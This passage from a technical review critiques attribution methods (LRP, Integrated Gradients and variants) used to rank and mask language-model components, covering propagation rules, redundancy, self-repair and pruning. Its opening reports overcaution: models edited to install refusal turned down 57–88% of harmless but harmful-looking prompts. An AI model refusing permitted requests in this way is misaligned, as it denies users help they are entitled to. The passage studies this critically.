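The low refusal rate on CAST's harmless prompts makes the edited model look better than it is. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, so the model seems to respond largely to how a request looks. Masks for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 22 to 34 points, a drop that didn't show up in perplexity.

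The medical and legal masks do far more damage. They have to cover about 10% of the rows, which raises perplexity to between 40 and 52 and reduces GSM8K accuracy to zero. The refusal rates for these domains come from a model that has lost most of its abilities.

Another weakness is that the method selects rows by the first words of a refusal, and the classifier that judges the replies is also sensitive to such phrases. A model that had only learned to open with "Unfortunately" could do well on both. Eswar and colleagues argue against this by testing the hate and crime masks on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests in 45 categories, where the models refused 76% to 98% of requests. This shows that the effect extends to new topics, but the same classifier judged the replies, so it doesn't fully rule out that the models learned only the opening phrases.

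#### Different rows with the same effect

LRP and IG both install refusal, but they choose almost entirely different rows. When each method masks the top 1% of rows, the rows in both masks make up 3% to 6% of the rows in either mask, in every model and domain. This means that about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows chosen by one method are also chosen by the other. Two random masks of this size would share one in 100.

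IG achieves a higher refusal rate than LRP in nine of ten cases on the two small Llama models, while the two methods split the domains evenly on the larger Llama and Qwen. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP's top rows for hate are more often in the last third of the layers and IG's in the first third.

LRP's top rows are only slightly concentrated in the gate and up matrices. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, these matrices contain 78% of the top rows and 67% of all rows. In Qwen3-8B, the figures are 69% and 63%. Eswar and colleagues take the 78% as a sign that refusal is concentrated in these matrices, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the matrices contain most of the model's rows anyway.

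The masks also overlap between related domains. In Qwen3-8B, the LRP masks for hate and crime share more than 60% of their rows, so neither is specific to one type of harm. Masks for hate or crime overlap much less with those for medical or legal requests.

Eswar and colleagues claim that their masks are sufficient and specific, but explicitly do not claim that they are necessary. Masks over different rows can produce the same refusal, so the rows in any one mask can't be taken as the place that determines whether the model complies.

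## Errors that come from the propagation rules

Conservation constrains only the sum of the relevance scores. A rule that gave the whole logit to the first word of every prompt would satisfy it, regardless of how the model used that word. How the rules divide relevance determines whether the scores predict the effects of masking, and the rules for products and for the softmax are the weakest.

### Scores that depend on how a function is written

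You et al. (October 2025) illustrate the problem with products by multiplying three inputs, 2, 3 and 4. Each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two factors, as in AttnLRP. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets half of the relevance and the 2 and the 3 get a quarter each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets half instead.

| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
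|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any of the three inputs to zero makes their product zero, so they are equally important. Both LRP versions conserve relevance, but each ranks one input above the others only because of the order of the multiplications.

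The principle they break, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same explanation. Leave-one-out satisfies it because it uses only the network's outputs. Earlier researchers had found that LRP could violate it in networks with ReLUs or batch normalisation. When biases keep their share of the relevance, the basic rule satisfies it for the inputs of a ReLU network, because the rule matches Gradient×Input and identical functions have identical gradients. The half rule violates it again because an input loses half of its relevance at every product it passes through.

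Attention multiplies queries by keys and then multiplies the result by values. AttnLRP's scores are therefore one half of the Gradient×Input scores for values, and one quarter for queries and keys. If the model could multiply keys by values first, the factor for queries would be one half. The ranking of rows within $W_Q$ doesn't change, because they all have the same factor. In a global ranking, however, rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ look less important relative to rows of $W_V$ than they would with another grouping.

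The softmax prevents such regrouping in a standard transformer, so You et al. tested the effect in a one-layer model without softmax. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from 14 × 14 pixel images, and it reached 85% accuracy. Using the same weights, they then computed $QK^\top V$ as both $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$, and compared the resulting pixel scores with the effect of setting each pixel to zero.

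| Method | Correlation between the two orders | With leave-one-out, $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 for one, −0.07 for the other |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 for both |

The order clearly changes AttnLRP's scores, but it can't be the main reason they disagree with leave-one-out, because they disagree about equally in both orders. Integrated Gradients' scores don't change with the order at all, and they still don't agree with leave-one-out. The sign of their correlation with leave-one-out is also hard to interpret, because the researchers first rescaled each image's scores to sum to one, which reverses every sign when the original sum is negative.

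Methods that attach a rule to every basic operation are more exposed to this problem, because the same layer can consist of different operations in different code. Under the addition rule that Lee and Millan Arias suggest for DynamicLRP, which splits relevance by absolute size, a term's relevance can depend even on how a sum is grouped. If the sum 4 − 3 + 2 = 3 has a relevance of 3, the 2 gets a relevance of 2 when the first two terms are added first, but only 0.24 when the last two are. Under the basic rule, it gets 2 either way. Still, on the reading-comprehension set SQuADv2, DynamicLRP's most relevant token was in the answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large.

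You et al. suggest propagating relevance through a whole attention block in one step, much as researchers merge batch normalisation into the layer before it. They don't develop or test such a rule.

### How the softmax rule goes wrong

You et al. describe two errors in propagating relevance through a softmax. One occurs when all the attention logits are equal. The softmax then attends equally to every token by default, and LRP may credit the tokens for a pattern they didn't cause. This objection applies more to older rules than to AttnLRP, which multiplies each score by the logit. If the logits are all zero, AttnLRP's hidden bias absorbs all the relevance that reaches the softmax.

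The other error comes from replacing the softmax with a linear approximation. You et al. point to logits that are large but similar, where the attention weights look flat even though removing one input could change them completely. The two-token head from the section on attention shows how far off the scores can be. Its values are 2 and −1, its query is 1, and its keys equal the attention logits. The table compares AttnLRP's score for the first key with the effect of setting that key to zero, where the output's relevance is set equal to the output itself.

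| Attention logits | Weight on first token | AttnLRP score of first key | Effect of masking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.147 | 0.693 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.9997 | 0.002 | 1.50 |

With two logits of 20, the score is too high because it grows in proportion to the logit, whereas the attention weight can't fall below zero. With logits of 8 and 0, the first token has nearly all the attention, so the slopes of the softmax are close to zero. This makes the score far too low, since removing that token's key cuts the output from 2.0 to 0.5.

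The last row matters most for masking. A head that reliably picks out one token has this kind of sharp attention, so its query and key weights may receive relevance scores close to zero even though the head depends on them. A least-relevant-first (LeRF) mask would then remove those weights early.

### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

To measure the error in a real transformer, You et al. used two 12-layer BERT models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, one for single sentences (SST) and the other for full reviews (IMDB). They hid one token at a time from the attention layers, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively, either least relevant first (LeRF) or most relevant first (MoRF), and measured the gap between the two curves.

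| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers and ignores everything else.

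On single sentences, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. On full reviews, the two methods agree with it about equally well. You et al. think this may be because tokens in longer texts are more strongly related to one another. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But CP-LRP both skips the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the equal split.

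#### Which layers cause the disagreement

You and colleagues then used CP-LRP's attention rule in some layers and AttnLRP's in the rest. On SST, switching only layer 10 to CP-LRP raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Switching any one of the first three layers raised it by at most 0.01, and switching layer 12 had no effect. Switching the last six layers together raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve.

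On IMDB, by contrast, switching the first seven to nine layers gives the best correlation, 0.30. Switching only the last two lowers the correlation to 0.20 but widens the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves from 6.36 to 6.67. The scores therefore become worse at predicting single removals but better at ordering cumulative ones. The finding that the error is concentrated in middle and late layers holds for SST, but only partly for IMDB.

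Mixing the two variants' rules may work better than using either alone. On SST, using AttnLRP's rule in the first two layers and CP-LRP's in the other ten gave a correlation of 0.53 and a gap of 0.95, both better than either variant achieved. You et al. found this setting among dozens they tried on the same data, so it needs testing on other data.

#### Single and cumulative removal

In the cumulative test, AttnLRP and CP-LRP both have larger gaps than leave-one-out, slightly larger on SST and more than twice as large on IMDB. This raises a question about using leave-one-out as the standard, since a ranking can disagree with it and still be better for removing many tokens.

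Redundancy is one likely reason that leave-one-out does worse than LRP. If a review includes both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either word changes little because the other remains. Leave-one-out therefore gives both low scores, and both are removed early when the least relevant tokens go first (LeRF). LRP can divide the relevance between the two words, so that both stay until late. The IMDB comparison also puts leave-one-out at some disadvantage, because the researchers scored single tokens but removed blocks of 16.

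A relevance score's accuracy also depends on the method of removal. Hiding a token shifts its attention weight to the other tokens. In the two-token head with logits of 1 and 0, hiding the first token lowers the output by 2.193, from 1.193 to −1. Setting that token's value to zero lowers the output by only 1.462, exactly as CP-LRP predicts. Masking a row of $W_V$ is closer to zeroing a value than to hiding a token, so a score that predicts the effect of hiding tokens may not be a good predictor of the effect of masking rows.

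#### Evidence in AttnLRP's favour

Other tests gave different results. AttnLRP beat CP-LRP by a wide margin when Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively in Llama 2-7B. Arras and colleagues found AttnLRP better than CP-LRP at locating a verb's subject in BERT and Llama but worse in GPT-2. Which variant works better in BERT therefore depends on the test.

More recent results don't settle the matter. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks. It explains the difference between the logit of the wrong token and the logit of a token that would have led the model back toward a correct answer. In a perturbation test on 60 such mistakes, AttnLRP and CP-LRP performed about equally well. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests LRP on three models of gene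 activity in cells, two of them built on the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The test masks genes in an order computed from a separate set of cells. LRP was more faithful than the other explanation methods on all three models.

All of these results concern inputs. The two errors in the algebra apply to any model that uses the same rules, but the correlations of 0.22 and 0.52 depend on BERT. The experiment doesn't show what they would be for heads or rows in a large language model. You et al. say it remains to be seen whether their findings hold for other architectures. The SST result also doesn't make CP-LRP a better selector overall, because CP-LRP still can't rank the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

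### Testing the rules on components

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Path Attribution*, come closer to the question of masking, with tests on the heads and neurons of larger models. They first released the work in March 2026. Their method, also called Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), sends a vector backwards instead of relevance scores. The vector starts as the direction in the residual stream that raises the target token's logit. Each layer then adds what its own paths send back:

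$$t_{\text{mid}} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{FFN}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{attn}}\big(t_{\text{mid}}\big)$$

A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector at that depth. The functions $g$ are weighted sums over the paths through a layer:

$$g_{\text{attn}} = \mu_Q\, g_Q + \mu_K\, g_K + \mu_V\, g_V, \qquad g_{\text{FFN}} = \mu_{\text{up}}\, g_{\text{up}} + \mu_{\text{gate}}\, g_{\text{gate}}$$

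The weights in each sum add up to one. By default, the weights are one half for values, one quarter each for queries and keys, and one half each for the up and gate paths.

These are AttnLRP's proportions. LTP also takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP, treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, and replaces the SiLU's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. With the default weights, LTP therefore amounts to AttnLRP written as a modified gradient. Jantsch and colleagues present it as a new method and don't use LRP as a baseline, but their results are useful evidence about LRP's rules.

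#### Keeping only the top-ranked components

Jantsch and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads and feed-forward neurons together. In one test they removed the top-ranked components, and in the other they kept only those. They tracked the probability of the correct next token as a percentage of its original value and calculated the area under each curve.

The removal test barely distinguishes between the better methods, because with all of them, removing the top components brings the probability close to zero. The table shows the areas when only the top components remain. The tasks are completing factual statements and the indirect-object task from the previous section. "Gradient" is attribution patching, and "head activity" ranks attention heads by the size of their activations.

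| Model | Facts: LTP | Facts: gradient | Facts: head activity | Objects: LTP | Objects: gradient | Objects: head activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 123.5 | 81.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 | 84.4 | 93.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 136.5 | 120.8 | 92.6 | 127.2 | 76.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 105.2 | 42.0 | 74.1 | 54.9 | 32.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 187.6 | 51.7 | 74.3 | 126.9 | 54.1 | 78.5 |

LTP beats the plain gradient everywhere in the table, which supports the modified rules. But on GPT-2 Large, the gradient has the larger area on both tasks, although LTP restores the original probability with fewer components.

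On the indirect-object task, ranking heads by activity beats LTP in two of the four models. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the target is a single logit. Some components help the right answer by lowering the logits of wrong ones, and LTP's scores don't reflect this. Using a logit difference as the target should reduce the problem, but Jantsch and colleagues didn't test this.

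An area above 100 means that the partial model favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because the ranking leaves out components that reduce support for that answer. The measure gives these partial models higher scores, even though a faithful circuit should reproduce the full model's behaviour.

LTP's scores also agree unevenly with the effects measured by activation patching. Across all heads, the correlation was 0.80 but the rank correlation was only 0.39. A few heads with large effects can produce a high correlation even if the scores rank the remaining heads poorly, and compression depends on that ranking.

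#### Changing the split

Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weights, which tests the propagation rules more directly. The table shows results for components of Llama-3.1-8B on the indirect-object task. The score is the area when keeping the top components minus the area when removing them. A random ranking scores 5.7.

| Part varied | Split of the relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | All to values, as in CP-LRP | 29.1 |
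| Attention | Half to values, as in AttnLRP | 87.7 |
| Attention | None to values | 54.1 |
| Feed-forward | All to the up path | 45.0 |
| Feed-forward | Half to each path, as in AttnLRP | 87.7 |
| Feed-forward | 90% to the gate path | 153.4 |
| Feed-forward | All to the gate path | 144.4 |

At each product, every one of these splits hands on the same total, yet the score ranges from 29 to 153.

On the indirect-object task, CP-LRP's attention rule does far worse than AttnLRP's, whereas on SST in BERT it did better. The indirect-object task may be especially difficult for CP-LRP because some of the heads involved work mainly through the queries of later heads, and CP-LRP sends no relevance to queries. This result comes from one model and one task.

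The best feed-forward split is far from the half rule. Its score of 153 again includes overshooting, so it isn't clear that this split gives a more faithful circuit, but the half rule's derivation from Shapley values evidently doesn't make it the best choice for ranking components. The same changes matter less for input tokens in film reviews. An equal split in attention scores 38.3 and an all-values split scores 28.4, while the best feed-forward setting gains less than one point over the half rule. A rule tuned on input tokens may therefore be a poor choice for components.

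Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that a first-order method ignores interactions between components, and they expect it to fail where components depend strongly on one another.

### Relevance and word order

Attention alone treats a text as an unordered set of tokens, so transformers also encode each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP variants lose the relevance that belongs to this positional encoding.

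Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to the token's embedding $E_i$ before the first layer. Here the loss is easy to see. Relevance arrives at the sum, and the basic rule gives the position its share:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(E_i + P_i)$$

If an entry of the token embedding is 3 and the matching entry of the position vector is 1, the relevance of their sum is divided between them in that proportion. When the sum has a relevance of 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2. Earlier methods reported only the 6, but Bakish and colleagues keep both.

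Llama, Qwen, Gemma and many other current models use rotary encoding instead. In every layer, they rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. For each position $i$ and layer $k$, Bakish and colleagues apply the half rule to the product of the rotation matrix $M_{i,k}$ with the query or key:

$$R(M_{i,k}) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde Q_{i,k}) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde K_{i,k})$$

Here $\tilde Q$ and $\tilde K$ are the rotated queries and keys. A token's final score is its positive embedding relevance plus its positive position relevance from all layers.

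Rotary encoding doesn't by itself break conservation. A rotation is linear, so one can treat it as a fixed weight matrix and pass all the relevance to the query or key. This leaves open whether position should receive some of that relevance.

Bakish and colleagues tested the scores by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance. The table shows the squared error in the model's output when adding tokens, where lower is better.

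| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position relevance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Llama-2-7B quantised, film reviews | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, next token | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

Adding position relevance reduces the error in every row, by between 3% and 39%. The 51% improvement that Bakish and colleagues report for TinyLlama is for position relevance alone. In the test that removes tokens from TinyLlama's texts, the combined scores have a slightly higher error than AttnLRP, 4.08 compared with 4.03. A second measure, the area under the activation curve, improves only a little, for example from 0.779 to 0.796 on Llama-2-7B. In vision transformers, the combined scores improve the order for removing the least relevant patches first,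 but AttnLRP does better in half of the tests that remove the most relevant first.

The repair helps the quantised model about as much as it helps the original, but this doesn't show whether quantisation changes which components LRP ranks highest.

Some of the gain comes from how Bakish and colleagues add up the scores. Without separate positive sums for each layer, the area under the activation curve on Llama-2-7B falls to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. It's also doubtful that the rotary scores isolate position. The formula gives a rotation half of the relevance its query and key receive, whether they match because of word order or meaning. The strong results for position relevance alone may only show that queries and keys carry information about which tokens matter, which would support sending relevance through them, as AttnLRP does.

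The repair changes component scores less than token scores. A position vector at the input receives relevance only after it has passed through every layer, so the scores of heads, neurons and rows don't change. With rotary encoding, relevance assigned to the rotations would no longer reach the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ or the layers before them. If half the relevance is assigned to the rotations, the scores of these rows are halved, which would push them further down a global ranking. Bakish and colleagues didn't test how the repair affects masking components.

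## Errors that come from ranking and masking

A mask can fail even when every component has a reasonable score. LRP scores each component while all the others are in place, but a mask removes many at once. Removing a set of components can do much more or much less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

### When two neurons do the same job

Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ each output 1, and the next step caps their sum at 1:

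$$y = \min(a + b,\ 1)$$

The output has a relevance of 1. The identity rule passes it back through the cap, and the basic rule divides it between two equal contributions, so each neuron gets 0.5. Removing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, because the other still brings the sum up to the cap, but removing both reduces the output to 0.

Suppose masking either of two neurons alone doesn't change the output, but masking both changes it by 1. Leave-one-out scores each neuron at zero, which is right for each one alone but wrongly suggests that masking both is safe. LRP's scores are too high for each neuron alone, but they add up to 1, the effect of masking both.

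Neither method reliably picks the best mask. If a third neuron $c$ contributes 0.4 directly, the output is 1.4. The table shows the output after masking one or two of the three neurons, lowest score first.

| Neurons masked | Best possible | LRP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

LRP masks $c$ first, although masking $a$ would have done no harm. Leave-one-out masks $a$ and then $b$, which removes their whole contribution. The best order is $a$, $c$, $b$, but a single round of scores can't produce it, because identical neurons get identical scores and are ranked next to each other.

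Recomputing the scores after each removal helps. Once $a$ is removed, the leave-one-out effect of $b$ rises from 0 to 1, so $c$ is removed next. With LRP, one could mask a few percent of the rows, recompute the relevances and repeat, though in this example LRP would still start with $c$. Eswar and colleagues compute all their scores once, on the intact model.

Real models show a similar pattern. When Mishra removed attention heads from four small models, accuracy on maths problems stayed near its original level and then fell sharply, reaching half when 12% to 15% of the heads were gone. Redundant heads would explain this, but accuracy would fall abruptly even without redundancy, because a maths answer needs every step to be right.

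LRP and IG mask mostly different rows to make the model refuse, but this is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. If masking either set stops the model from complying, then compliance depends on both sets, and neither can make up for the loss of the other.

### How later layers offset the damage

Language models have no explicit cap, but their later layers can hide damage in a similar way. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to learn backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual heads and to the full range of training text. The compensation was noisy and incomplete, and its size varied from head to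 head.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured where the compensation comes from. They removed the heads that copy the right name in the indirect-object task and tracked the logit of that name minus the logit of the repeated name. The drop they measured, $H$, breaks down exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads. Some later heads normally suppress the name that the model is about to predict, and $R$ is how much this suppression weakens. $B$ is the change in what all the other heads and feed-forward layers contribute, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

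Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of compensation. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this, the other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

Compensation depends strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing heads that had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its original margin, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12 logits. One reason is that the small model normally applies about 1.1 logits of suppression, which can weaken when heads are missing. The large model applies only 0.2.

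A masking test on a small model can therefore make a mask look safer than it would be in a large one. A large model could have more spare parts and still compensate less well for losing an important one. This could explain a seemingly contrary result in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, where the larger of the Llama models tolerated equal or heavier pruning. That method searches for parts the model can do without, whereas Gupta and colleagues removed heads that the task needs.

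#### Opposition that is already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components don't switch on to repair damage. Some components already oppose an important neuron in the intact model, and their opposition shrinks when that neuron's signal does. To test this, they varied the signal of one or two neurons that carry a model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the judgement:

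$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The strength $\lambda$ of the true-or-false signal is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when it has the opposite value. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each component's contribution at different strengths, and a negative slope $\gamma$ means that the component opposes the signal. Of 81 components across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The lines also predicted contributions at strengths not used to fit them, so the response looks gradual, at least over the range tested.

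LRP can account for a later component that partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts 30% of the head's output, or 3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 7. A score based on direct contribution would give the head 10. LRP also passes the neuron's relevance of −3 back to the head, so the head's total is 7, which equals the effect of removing the head.

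This works only if relevance can follow the path. The suppressing heads in the indirect-object task use attention to locate the name, but CP-LRP sends no relevance through attention weights, so it cannot trace that step. No LRP variant described here accounts for changes in the normalisation divisor.

When both components are masked, the head's original score is also too low. A ranking by absolute score masks the opposing neuron first, because 3 is smaller than 7, and removing the head then lowers the output by 10. Gupta and colleagues make the same point about pruning, which can remove useful heads together with the components that would have compensated for them.

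### How many reference texts LRP needs

The scores also depend on how many texts go into the average. Hatefi and colleagues varied this number while masking half the weights of TinyLlama. Wanda needed few texts. LRP gave unstable results with small reference sets and improved as they grew:

| Selector | Reference texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 128 | 11.52 |
| LRP | 128 | 11.85 |
| LRP | 8,192 | 11.35 |

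LRP does better than Wanda here, but it uses 64 times as many texts. Hatefi and colleagues couldn't run Wanda on more than 1,024 texts because its official code needed too much GPU memory. At about five seconds per text, scoring 8,192 texts with LRP would take more than 11 hours. The 11.35 may come from a single set of texts, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the standard error with 128 texts was only 0.01.

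LRP needs more data than Wanda because its scores are signed and depend on what the model predicts. Suppose a weight's relevance varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 4 around a true mean of 0.1. An average over 128 texts has a standard error of 0.35, which is much larger than the mean. With 8,192 texts, the error falls to 0.04. Ranking by absolute value makes this worse, because a useless weight with a noisy average of −0.35 ranks above a weight with a true score of 0.1. Wanda doesn't average signed scores, and Hatefi and colleagues found that the distribution of its scores hardly changed even with a single text.

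LRP may therefore have been at a disadvantage in the 2026 audit. Its 128 texts have at most 128 tokens each, so together they contain no more tokens than eight of the texts that Hatefi and colleagues used. The audit also tested smaller sets, but LRP's results showed no clear trend. With 10% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows masked, LRP's perplexity was 143 with 8 texts, 124 with 32 and 219 with 128. Eswar and colleagues describe the results as converging smoothly, which fits IG much better than LRP. They didn't test whether thousands of texts would help.

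### Stable rankings that choose badly

People sometimes take a stable ranking as a sign of a reliable selector, because a method that produces the same order from different texts at least seems to measure something real. Eswar and colleagues tested this by comparing the rankings from 8 texts with those from 128. The table shows the rank correlation for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the share of rows the two 30% masks have in common, and the LeRF perplexity at 30% with 128 texts.

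| Selector | Rank correlation | Rows in common | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed over rows | 0.9998 | 99% | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 97% | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 86% | 98 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 84% | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 78% | 830 |

Wanda and mean activation each produce almost the same ranking of rows every time, but they consistently choose badly. Magnitude uses no texts, so its ranking never changes, yet its mask is worse than either of theirs. Results on Qwen3-8B follow the same pattern.

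IG is more stable than LRP on both models and also chooses better rows, so instability isn't an advantage in itself. Stability is useful for showing how much a ranking depends on the sample of texts, but it doesn't show whether the ranking predicts the effect of masking.

Different masks can do similar damage. The masks LRP chooses from 8 and 128 texts differ in 22% of their rows, but they give perplexities of 1,092 and 830, both far above the original model's 10.6. Overlap between masks is therefore a poor substitute for measuring each mask's effect.

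### Combining LRP with Integrated Gradients

Eswar and colleagues attribute the success of averaging LRP's and IG's ranks to agreement, because rows that both methods rank low are more likely to be dispensable. They tested the explanation on two models with several control masks:

| Rows masked | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LRP alone | 830 | 724 |
| IG alone | 98 | 229 |
| LRP and IG combined | 66 | 187 |
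| LRP combined with shuffled IG ranks | 119 | 276 |
| Random, same number per layer as LRP | 459 | 649 |
| Random, same number per layer as IG | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| In the lowest 30% of both methods | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| In the lowest 30% of LRP only | 28.0 | 63.1 |
| In the lowest 30% of IG only | 28.3 | 41.7 |

Shuffling the IG ranks removes all their information about the rows, yet averaging LRP's ranks with the shuffled ones still lowers perplexity from 830 to 119. Measured by loss, this is about three quarters of the improvement from the real IG ranks, and on Qwen it is about 70%. Most of the benefit of averaging LRP's ranks with IG's therefore comes from adding noise to LRP's ranking.

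Masking random rows works better than masking the rows LRP chooses when both methods mask the same number of rows in each layer. The difference is clear on LLaMA and slight on Qwen. At a masking rate of 30%, LRP's advantage over fully random masking therefore comes from how it distributes the mask across layers, and its choice of rows within each layer reduces that advantage. IG's choice of rows, by contrast, works far better than random rows from the same layers.

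Redundancy could explain why noise helps LRP. If similar rows get similar scores, LRP masks them all together, whereas a noisier ranking leaves some in place. Nobody has tested this. Shuffling the ranks also changes how many of the masked rows come from each layer, which could explain the improvement instead.

IG's ranks add more than noise, because the combined ranking beats both IG alone and the version with IG's ranks shuffled. No control averages IG's ranks with shuffled LRP ranks, so we can't tell how much LRP's information adds to IG's.

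#### Masks of different sizes

The last three masks in the table look best, but they probably contain fewer rows than the others. Eswar and colleagues don't give the masks' sizes. The 30% of rows that LRP ranks lowest and the 30% that IG ranks lowest overlap by about two thirds, so about 20% of all rows are in both lists, about 10% are only in the LRP list, and about 10% are only in the IG list.

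Comparing masks of similar size casts doubt on Eswar and colleagues' conclusion that the rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal than those on which they agree. With 10% of LLaMA's rows masked, perplexity is 16.2 for the combined ranking and 18.3 for IG, both better than the 28.0 for the rows that only LRP ranks low. On Qwen, the combined ranking, IG and LRP all do better at 10% than either mask built from disagreement.

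The mask of rows that both methods rank low is harder to judge. If it covers about 20% of the rows, its perplexity of 10.7 would be remarkably low, since the combined ranking reaches 30.0 at that rate. But masking only the lowest 10% of the combined ranking raises perplexity to 16.2, and more than half of those rows must also be in the shared mask. The shared mask may therefore have been much smaller than its description implies.

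### The study of reasoning models

Mishra's November 2026 study of pruning reasoning models scored heads by mean replacement and neurons by attribution patching. It didn't test LRP, so its results are reasons for caution when choosing what to remove, not measurements of LRP's errors.

Final-answer tokens are a poor target for scoring heads because the written reasoning already reveals the answer, leaving little for the scores to measure. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, one head held 97% of the total importance, and the rest of the ranking was nearly arbitrary. When accuracy fell by about 30 points, as described earlier, only 56% to 64% of the replies still gave an answer in the expected format, compared with more than 97% when Mishra scored heads by the reasoning tokens.

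However, the concentration of importance in one head doesn't explain the damage. Accuracy fell even further in the ordinary model of the same size, where the top head held only 26% of the importance.

Mishra also concludes that this pruning destroys reasoning while barely changing perplexity, but the detailed results only partly support this. In the small DeepSeek model, the loss on the reasoning tokens rose by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by about 24. Perplexity failed to show damage only in the two larger models, where pruning by answer tokens left a slightly lower loss than pruning by reasoning tokens, and the accuracy results for those models were inconclusive. Measuring accuracy as well as perplexity is still sound advice, and the refusal masks support it better, because they greatly reduced the model's ability in maths with little change in perplexity.

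#### Groups of a hundred neurons

The study's other main finding concerns the smallest unit that one can score. Mishra scored neurons on two separate halves of the reference texts and compared the rankings:

| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

In a model with about 250,000 neurons, rankings become reproducible only when each group contains about 100 neurons. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. Removing all 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, although the neurons' separate effects summed to a negative number in every group.

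The evidence for cancellation is weak. The typical effect of a single neuron was about a quarter of the smallest change that the experiment could distinguish from rounding error, and adding up 100 such measurements can turn a small systematic error into a large total. The experiment was too imprecise to measure the importance of single neurons, so it doesn't prove that they have none.

LRP avoids the rounding error that comes from subtracting two nearly equal losses. But its scores for single neurons are equally hard to check, because the effect of masking one neuron is too small to measure. For a group of neurons, one can measure the effect of masking and compare it with the sum of their scores.

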